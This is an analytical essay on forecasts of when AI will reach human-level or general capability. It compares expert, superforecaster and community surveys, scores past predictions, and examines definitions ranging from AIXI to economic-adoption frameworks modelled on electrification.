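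The condition also makes sceptics sound less sceptical. A panelist who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2100 still has to assume it arrives by then and name a year. If she says 2070, her answer counts as much towards the median year as that of a colleague who is 99% sure AGI will arrive before 2100. In the ESPAI, by contrast, such doubts push the combined date later.

### Dates for different tests

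The ESPAI's December 2024 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, whereas the LEAP experts' answers, treated as a single person's, imply a date in the late 2050s for AGI. This is odd because HLMI includes physical work and, unlike LEAP's AGI, allows no exceptions for difficult tasks or higher costs. LEAP's definition is stricter only in requiring commercial availability, a majority vote and better performance than the 90th percentile, and it is hard to believe that these requirements add fifteen years.

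The two groups may have different views. They also had different amounts of time to think, and a definition that mentions every non-physical occupation may remind people of hard cases, as the ESPAI's occupation questions seem to. Choosing between these explanations would require asking both groups the same question.

The same people can give different dates for different definitions of advanced AI. In LEAP's eighth survey, the superforecasters' median date for AI to succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks was 2028, 19 years before their conditional date for AGI. The experts' dates for the two milestones were 20 years apart. The superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts on both questions, although in the first three surveys they had usually expected less progress when the two groups differed.

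Metaculus also has two questions about AGI, and neither resembles LEAP's. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a Turing test, solve language puzzles that need common sense, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn a difficult Atari game from a limited amount of play. The harder one requires a system to pass a longer Turing test, answer questions in many academic subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car. Metaculus forecasters have generally expected AI to pass the harder tests several years after the easier ones.

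A system that no employer would want could pass both sets of tests. A machine that can assemble a model car isn't necessarily a competent accountant, and neither question covers the cost of running the system. But a system could also qualify as AGI for LEAP without being able to handle the car's parts, since LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. So a Metaculus date earlier than 2050 doesn't necessarily contradict the LEAP panel.

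## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but the first ESPAI also covered narrower milestones with much earlier dates, which Grace and colleagues expected to show how reliable the experts were. They listed six in the abstract of their 2017 paper. These six are a fair sample because they chose them before anyone knew the outcomes.

| Milestone | What the question required | 50% date | Late 2026 |
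|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate most types of text in most popular languages about as well as a fluent bilingual person with no training in translation | 2024 | Probably met |
| School essay | Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Probably met, but the detectors are a problem |
| Truck driver | Machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Not demonstrated |
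| Retail salesperson | The same | 2031 | Not demonstrated |
| Bestseller | Write a novel or short story good enough to reach the *New York Times* list | 2049 | Disputed |
| Surgeon | Machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people | 2053 | Not demonstrated |

The 2026 verdicts are judgements, because hardly any of these conditions has an agreed test. It is also hard to show that a task isn't yet feasible, because nobody outside the leading labs knows everything those labs could build within a year.

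Patrick Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, judged in February 2023 that the translation and essay milestones had not been met, though neither was due yet. In the comments under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader thought that a sample essay by GPT-3.5 fell just short of a high mark. Levermore replied that GPT-4 probably met the essay condition, though he hadn't looked closely. The part of that condition about plagiarism detectors is now outdated. In 2016 these programs looked for copied passages, which a language model can easily avoid. Some schools now also use software that looks for machine-written text, so an essay could pass a plagiarism check and still be flagged as machine-written.

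The bestseller condition is even harder to judge because sales depend on an author's fame and a publisher's marketing as well as on the writing. An AI novel might have missed the list despite being good enough, or reached it because people bought it as a curiosity.

The three jobs have stricter conditions than the three tasks. A truck that could drive itself only on certain highways wouldn't meet the condition for truck drivers, because people would still have to do the rest of the driving. But the forecast date is a year away, so this milestone isn't late.

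### All 32 tasks in 2023

Only two of the six dates have arrived, too few to judge any forecaster by. Levermore (2023) assessed all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey about six and a half years after the researchers answered it. He compared the results with their forecasts for the first five and a half years, to allow for the year a lab might need to build a system. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that 10 were, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

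Although the overall match was close, some individual forecasts were too early and others too late. The median researcher gave eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved within five and a half years. AI systems did four of these in that time: sorting very long lists, answering factual questions, grouping unfamiliar images and winning at poker. They did not beat the best players at StarCraft or at Angry Birds, beat novices at Atari games after twenty minutes of play, or fold laundry. They achieved six other tasks early, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python code, all of which had a median forecast date ten years after the survey.

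Levermore concludes that AI progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. He based this on only a few tasks and counted only achievements that labs had made public.

Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 (0.19 in another copy of the post). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. He calls the result fairly good, which seems generous. Giving every task the same 28% chance, enough to expect 9 successes out of 32, would have scored about 0.22, so the researchers' views about particular tasks improved the score very little.

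The researchers still had some idea which tasks would come sooner. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. He tried only one shuffle, and by his method the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, still clearly worse than 0.21. His scoring was also slightly unfair to the researchers. If they gave a task a 10% chance within five years and 50% within ten, he counted the forecast as 10%, although their estimate for five and a half years would have been a little higher.

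The score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 if every predicted wait had been one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if every wait had been shorter by the same factor. So up to early 2023, the researchers' forecasts for narrow tasks were not generally too late.

Some of the experts' later dates now look far too late. In 2016 they expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in about 34 years, or 2050. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad is for school students and has different problems, but after that result it is hard to believe that AI would need another 25 years to match the best Putnam entrants.

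### Tasks due by 2028

In October 2023, researchers gave two new tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. Grace and colleagues specified that AI would have to do each without further human input:

- Build a website from scratch that can handle payments, including the frontend, the backend and secure payment integration.
- Download an open-source language model and fine-tune it so that it does better on a chosen benchmark.

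The second milestone is very likely feasible already. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, includes fine-tuning a language model. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. The later score covers only five of the seven problems, but the milestone requires only an improvement, not expert performance.

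The payment site is less certain. AI could probably build a simple one, but handling money securely is demanding, and a complete, secure site could take a developer much longer than the three-hour tasks that METR had seen a model do fairly reliably by May 2026.

Judging by the order of tasks in the 2023 chart, respondents appear to have given at least 16 other tasks an even chance of being feasible by 2028. These include translating text and writing a school essay, but also several tasks that Levermore had already judged feasible in February 2023, such as playing poker and writing simple Python code. Grace and colleagues asked again about every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it.

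This complicates the finding that most task forecasts had become later since 2016. Respondents can only forecast future dates, and the dates forecast in 2016 for poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry had all passed by October 2023. The new dates therefore had to be later, even if machines had succeeded on time. For poker, the later date is not evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic.

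### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in particular fields, made forecasts on a common set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that could be judged by mid-2025.

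The results on four questions about AI tests surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to those results.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
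| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | *24.6%* | *9.7%* |

The four results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and the same models did well on several tests. It is fairer to count them as one or two large surprises than as four. If they had been independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

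Forecasters had also underestimated scores on these tests before the tournament. *AI forecasting two years in* describes forecasts for MATH and MMLU commissioned from the forecasting platform Hypermind, and reports that the actual scores were so high that the forecasters had considered them very unlikely.

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, but perhaps only because they expected more progress. Specialists may be optimistic about their own technology. Climate experts also expected more progress in their field than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among the experts and $4.50 among the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast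 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen, on which the no-change rule is hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it still did not outperform the trend rule.

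The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found practically no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk. This is discouraging for LEAP, which has the same goal, though 38 questions may be too few to reveal a weak correlation.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's experts also seem to have underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them what accuracy the best model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems, about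 five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

The result is less dramatic as a count of problems. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. On a set of 15, the median expert's forecast amounted to about two correct answers.

Luck can matter a lot with so few problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten equally good models tried, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. The record is the best result, so it partly reflects luck. It still counts for the forecast because the experts were asked about the best score, not a typical one.

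In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the median forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year. Some panelists may have seen the result before they answered.

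The experts' forecast implies that the length of these tasks would double about every seven months. At that pace, models would manage eight-hour tasks in autumn 2027, but the median expert forecast 2030, so most experts seem to have expected progress to slow. Starting from the May result, the same pace would take models past six hours by the end of 2026 and past eight in early 2027. One unusually good model is a poor basis for a trend, but the experts' forecasts allowed for little further progress in 2026.

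### Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030

People who expect advanced AI soon might make better forecasts. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 with the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. Epoch AI counts 421 participants, mostly followers of the AI Digest. Of these participants, 73% had experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all participants expected HLMI by 2030.

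| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
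| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, except that they underestimated Cybench by 20 points and OSWorld by almost 13. Some of them had an easier task because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. Two-thirds of the people on the leaderboard answered after that.

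Participants did much worse on revenue, which was nearly twice their forecast, partly because the survey gave them an old figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, but many participants assumed it would double or triple, so even with the right starting point they would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

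In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reasons that the participants' roughly accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But the benchmark results can't show whose date is right, because people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the year's results about as accurately as those who expected it sooner, and if anything slightly better.

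The participants' date may also refer to an easier event than the ESPAI's. Epoch AI quotes a definition that covers every task and seems to include robotics, but the AI Futures Project describes HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. If participants had only cognitive tasks in mind, their date of 2030 can't be compared directly with the 2023 ESPAI's 2047.

### Are the long dates too late?

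The simplest inference from these results is that people who underestimate AI on tests also give dates for HLMI and AGI that are too late. Nearly all the surprises in language, mathematics and coding were cases where AI did better than expected, and they surprised both experts and superforecasters. Someone who predicted 2050 because they expected AI to struggle with Olympiad mathematics until the 2030s should certainly choose an earlier date.

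However, the date for HLMI depends on the slowest kind of progress. In 2023, the tasks that AI was late to master, according to the first ESPAI's forecasts, were in games and robotics. Solving an Olympiad problem ten years early does not bring a laundry-folding robot any closer unless it also helps people build better robots. The early successes are therefore stronger evidence against LEAP's date of 2050, which leaves out physical work, than against the ESPAI's dates for when machines can do every task or occupation.

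The other inference is that a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a machine could do a whole job. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are unusually tidy, with quick feedback and few things happening at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests. Forecasters who expect similar scores disagree about how much those scores show. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, and a crucial reason is that Erdil thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards it.

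The revenue figures suggest that AI is useful outside of tests, because customers paid far more for it than even these enthusiasts expected. But revenue doesn't show how many kinds of work AI can do, since it could grow fivefold if five times as many people paid for help with the same few tasks.

Both inferences are probably partly right. The results justify earlier dates for AI's purely intellectual abilities, but by a smaller shift than the benchmark scores alone would suggest. They give much weaker grounds for changing the dates for every task or occupation, because those dates depend on work that hardly any of these tests covered.

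### A test that could separate the two

A useful forecast would pair a benchmark result with a measure of real work. For example, forecasters could agree on a random sample of paid software jobs to give to both machines and people, with customers judging the results without knowing who did the work. They would then estimate the chance that, within a year of succeeding at 80% of eight-hour test tasks, machines will do at least 90% of these jobs better and more cheaply than people.

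People who trust benchmarks might give machines a 70% chance of passing, and those who don't might give them 20%. A pass would then favour the first group by 3.5 to 1 (70% / 20%), and a failure would favour the second by about 2.7 to 1 (80% / 30%). One result wouldn't settle the matter. Because machines have the best chance in software, the same test would also have to cover other jobs, including physical ones such as wiring a house.

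METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that comes close to this approach. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI achieved certain evaluation results. These forecasts can be checked only if AI achieves those results, so it is most useful to ask about results that are likely within a few years.

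Murphy and colleagues also collect some forecasts about adoption, which are easier to check but harder to interpret. If AI scored higher than expected on tests but spread slowly through workplaces, it might be because AI couldn't do the work or because employers were cautious. Testing AI on the work itself would avoid this ambiguity.

The ESPAI's forecast for truck drivers will be the first of its whole-job forecasts to reach its date, in 2027. If machines can't do the job by then, that by itself will be weak evidence against the forecast, because the researchers put the chance at only 50%.

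## Full potential as a level of ability

The forecast about truck drivers can eventually be checked because people broadly agree on what the job involves, but "full potential" doesn't name a checkable event. No major survey seems to have asked for its date in those words. AI Impacts asks about HLMI and FAOL, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks about AGI, so none of these dates is a forecast of when AI will reach its full potential.

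Even specialists mix up the definitions that stand in for "full potential". Sarma and colleagues first describe HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. But when they discuss the 69-year gap in the 2023 ESPAI, they use Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is much easier to meet and which the ESPAI respondents never saw.

### Five choices

A survey would need a list of tasks to ask about full potential properly. The list might cover only paid work or also include tasks like raising a child. Leaving off even a few tasks can move the predicted date by decades, as happened with the 90% and 99% thresholds.

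The survey would also need a human standard, such as a typical adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. The choice matters because a typical adult can't translate Finnish into Japanese at all, so a machine could outdo one and still be useless as a translator. Sarma and colleagues describe a demanding definition, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which requires machines to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

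Whether to include cost is a harder choice, because cost isn't obviously part of ability. A system that does an accountant's work for a thousand times the salary is able to do the job, but it's too expensive to use. If the definition includes cost, the date depends on the price of chips and electricity as well as on what AI can do. Researchers must also specify whether physical work counts and whether machines have to master tasks that people invent later.

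Three of the surveys made these choices very differently.

| | ESPAI (HLMI) | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (HLMI) | LEAP (AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task | More than 90% of the tasks in the O*NET database | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | "Human workers" | The median person paid to do the task | A professional better than nine in ten colleagues in 2025 |
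| Cost | Lower than for people | Not mentioned | Up to five times as high as for people |
| Physical work | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Tasks invented later | Not mentioned | Excluded, because the list covers current occupations | Unclear |

### A list that keeps growing

Machines may never finish the list if it includes tasks invented later. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks today and machines can do 800 of them. Each year, machines master a tenth of the tasks they couldn't do before, and people invent 20 new ones that machines can't do yet. In the first year, machines master 20 of the remaining 200 tasks, but the 20 new ones bring the number they can't do back to 200, and the same happens every year after that.

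After fifty years, machines can do 1,800 of 2,000 tasks, more than twice as many as at the start. After 450 years they can do 9,800 of 10,000, or 98%, but still can't do 200. If people had invented no new tasks, only about one of the original 200 would be left for machines to learn after fifty years. So machines would be able to do every task on a fixed list in a little over fifty years, but will never be able to do every task on the growing list, even though they improve at the same rate in both cases.

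The example assumes that machines can't do the new tasks at first. But a machine with very general abilities might be able to do most of them as soon as someone thinks of them, and then the growth of the list would hardly matter.

The list can also change when people change their minds about what counts as intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that people once regarded memory and numerical calculation as hallmarks of intelligence, though both are now trivial for machines. They expected the concept to keep changing as technology advanced. If people replace each task with a harder one as soon as a machine masters it, machines will never complete the list.

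A survey can prevent this by freezing the list, as Zhang and her co-authors did, but a frozen list goes out of date. For example, a machine that could do every job that existed in 1900 might not be able to write software.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid lists of human tasks. They also wanted an absolute measure, because an IQ score only compares a person with other people, which isn't much help when one machine might be many orders of magnitude better than another. After studying informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers (some 70, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011)), they settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

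Their formula turns the sentence into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, could be a person, a fly or a program. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a chess opponent. The set E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward has a limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can explain a goal to a rat, or to many machines, but experimenters can reward the right behaviour.

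K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A game in which the left button always gives a reward needs a much shorter program than a realistic city does. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 5 and 8 bits. The simpler one would count 2³, or eight, times as much, so we can give it a weight of 8 and the complex one a weight of 1. One agent collects 90% of the possible reward in the simple environment and 10% in the complex one, while another collects 50% and 100%. The first agent scores 8 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1, or 7.3, and the second scores 8 × 0.5 + 1 × 1, or 5. The first agent ranks as more intelligent, although it fails almost completely in the complex environment. In the same way, a machine could score much higher on this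 measure without becoming any better at surgery.

### An ideal that no computer can run

AIXI, a theoretical design that Hutter had published earlier, has the highest possible score on this measure, which makes it an attractive answer to what "full potential" might mean. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all of them.

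No computer can run AIXI. To know that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment, someone has to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those never finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a given program will ever stop. A shorter program that has been running for a million years might still produce the right result tomorrow. AIXI has the same problem because it has to weigh infinitely many programs, and faster computers can't solve it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls Kolmogorov complexity an excellent measure whose major drawback is that nobody can compute it.

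*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests approximating the measure by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with something computable, such as Levin's Kt complexity, which depends on a program's running time as well as its length. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) considers the Speed Prior, which favours environments that are quick to compute. These substitutes make a real test conceivable, but each weights the environments differently, so two tests could rank the same machines differently.

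### Why a maximum gives no date

If full potential means AIXI's level of ability, no machine will ever reach it. Researchers could instead ask when a machine will reach 99% of AIXI's score, but nobody can calculate that score, or a human's, so nobody would know when a machine had reached 99%.

Even if the maximum level of ability could be measured, it would only show how far machines could go. Predicting when they will reach it also requires an estimate of how fast they are progressing. Hanson's method tries to estimate this from the fraction of the distance already covered, but nobody can calculate that fraction for universal intelligence.

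The formula also doesn't limit how long an agent may think or how much energy it may use. Real machines have limits on both, so the best machine anyone could build would fall short of AIXI by an unknown amount. That machine's ability would depend partly on physics and partly on how much people were willing to spend on it.

Matching humans is much easier to test for, but there is no reason to expect progress to stop there. Chess programs overtook the best human players around the turn of the century and have kept improving since. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, as in the 2023 wave, the median respondent thought machines would probably be far better than people at every profession within thirty years of HLMI. If that is right, the HLMI date is too early to use as the date of full potential, possibly by decades.

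### Levels of AGI

Sixteen years after the paper on universal intelligence, Legg helped produce a more practical scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) rates AI systems by comparing them with people.

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
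| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

The phrase "skilled adults" deals with the translation problem, because the machine is compared with people who know both languages. Each system also gets a label for breadth, either narrow or general. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a narrow virtuoso. The leading chatbots of 2023 and 2024 reached only the first general level, "Emerging AGI", but that rating shouldn't be applied to the systems of 2026.

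Two labels give only a coarse measure of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale with five levels of generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The levels are based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. On this scale, a system can work in most human cognitive domains without mastering them all.

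*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the levels also make it harder to change the standard after seeing the results, because the question no longer depends on a single threshold. But there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, so someone who dislikes a result can still argue for a harder test.

Level 5, the top level, isn't a maximum either, since it would include both a machine slightly better than the best human at everything and one a thousand times better.

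### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking, and it adapts tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten areas, each worth ten points, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of statistical research into human abilities.

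| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| *Total* | *27* | *57* |

These totals cover only two models, which is far too few to predict when AI will reach 100. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and AI would reach 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten areas didn't improve at all, so extrapolating each area separately implies that AI would never reach 100. That second calculation also can't allow for a breakthrough in memory.

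Hendrycks and his co-authors warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, unable to store anything new. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten areas and accept that other weights would be reasonable. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether newer models have come close.

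The scale deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. GPT-5 got ten out of ten in mathematics, but the subjects tested stop at calculus. A system with 100 points would match a very capable educated person, but there could still be a lot of mathematics it didn't know.

### Disagreement about the present

Without an agreed test, researchers can disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Cybernews surveyed its 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech, 23 of them (22.3%) thought AGI already existed and four (3.9%) thought nobody could ever build it.

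These respondents could all have tried the same public AI systems that week, so different expectations about the future can't explain why only some answered "already exists". The definition left room for disagreement because it didn't specify how wide a "wide range" of intellectual tasks had to be. Two researchers who agree about the result of every test could still answer differently if one thinks poor long-term memory is a minor gap and the other thinks it rules out general intelligence.

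Some answers are hard to reconcile, since 22.3% thought AGI already existed but only 19.4% thought current methods were enough to reach it. If everyone answered both questions, at least three people thought AGI existed but did not say that current methods were enough to reach it. More than half, 52.4%, thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

The survey also covered superintelligence, meaning AI considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. 5.9% of respondents thought it already existed, and 12.7% expected it to take more than 25 years.

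Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the exact share doesn't mean much. But the disagreement is a problem for any survey that asks for a date. "How many years until AGI?" has no sensible answer for someone who thinks AGI already exists. A median that combines such people with those who expect AGI in 2050 mixes a dispute about what "AGI" means with one about how fast AI will improve.

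### Several endpoints instead of one

A survey could avoid much of this by asking, instead of about one endpoint, about several narrower ones, each with its own tasks, human standard and test. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of AI that matter for different reasons and whose order of arrival could vary. "Recursive AI" could carry out all AI research and development by itself, while "Replacement AI" would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. An AI could run cyberattacks on a power grid without being able to do either.

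Separate endpoints would also be more useful to governments, because officials could act on a specific event without first deciding whether to call it AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The researchers recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

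Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms have to narrow their questions to make them checkable, and that narrower targets are easier to reach, so the forecast dates are probably too early for AGI in the broader sense. Companies can train their systems specifically for a published test. The questions may also omit abilities that are hard to test, such as judging which research problem deserves a year of work.

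More endpoints also mean longer questionnaires or fewer answers to each question. If the 2,488 people who answered about HLMI or FAOL in 2023 had been split evenly among eight endpoints, each endpoint would have had 311 answers. With eight dates to choose from, most journalists would probably report the most exciting one.

Researchers also can't combine the separate dates into a date for full potential. Suppose four endpoints each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The chance that all four arrive by then could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how closely they are linked, and would be about 6% if they were independent. Researchers who want the date of the last one have to ask for it directly, and respondents would then need to consider the hardest task on the list, which they don't seem to do reliably.

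## Full potential as economic effect

In the economic sense, AI reaches its "full potential" only when firms and public institutions have reorganised around it and are getting most of the benefit. Journalists often mean something like this. Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential*, from 2026, is about how soon AI will transform business. Its forecast is later than that of AI's biggest boosters but earlier than that of the sceptics.

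Such transformations have been slow before. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830. An article from the IMF (2025) explains that industries using steam were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much. People also had to reorganise their work into factories to get the full benefit.

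### From power stations to productivity

The best-known comparison for AI is electricity. In 1990, many economists were puzzled that productivity was growing so slowly while microelectronics and other inventions were spreading. David (1990) argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that the same thing had happened with the dynamo, which generates electric power.

The History News Network reports that light bulbs were available by 1879 and that New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, reports in an account of David's work that by about 1900 only 3% of homes had electric light and electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery.

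The layout of factories was a large part of the problem. A steam-powered factory had one engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so builders stacked the machines on several floors around it. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor still had a building designed for steam.

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes how factories moved from this system to electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. During the transition, many factories used "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft for several related machines. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange them in the order of the work, on a single floor. The building could be lighter because it no longer had to support heavy shafts, and changing one department no longer meant stopping the whole plant.

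The gains show up in total factor productivity (TFP), which measures output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. TFP rose by 76% in the 1920s alone, compared with the 35% that thirty years of growth at 1% would produce. During that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than an invention in one or two industries.

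Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. Scrapping a steam plant that still worked usually didn't pay, and electricity became much cheaper only after 1914, when large power stations began to replace generators in individual factories. That shift also required political change, because utilities had to escape regulation by town governments before they could build regional networks.

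But David and Wright think electricity caused only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. The delay of roughly forty years therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electricity, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a standard waiting time for new technologies.

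### Between a model and its effects

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide the path from a new method to its effect on society into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example and a measure for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
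|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Application | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | A capable product may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

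HLMI and FAOL belong to the first stage because the ESPAI tells respondents to ignore adoption. Full potential in the economic sense requires all four stages.

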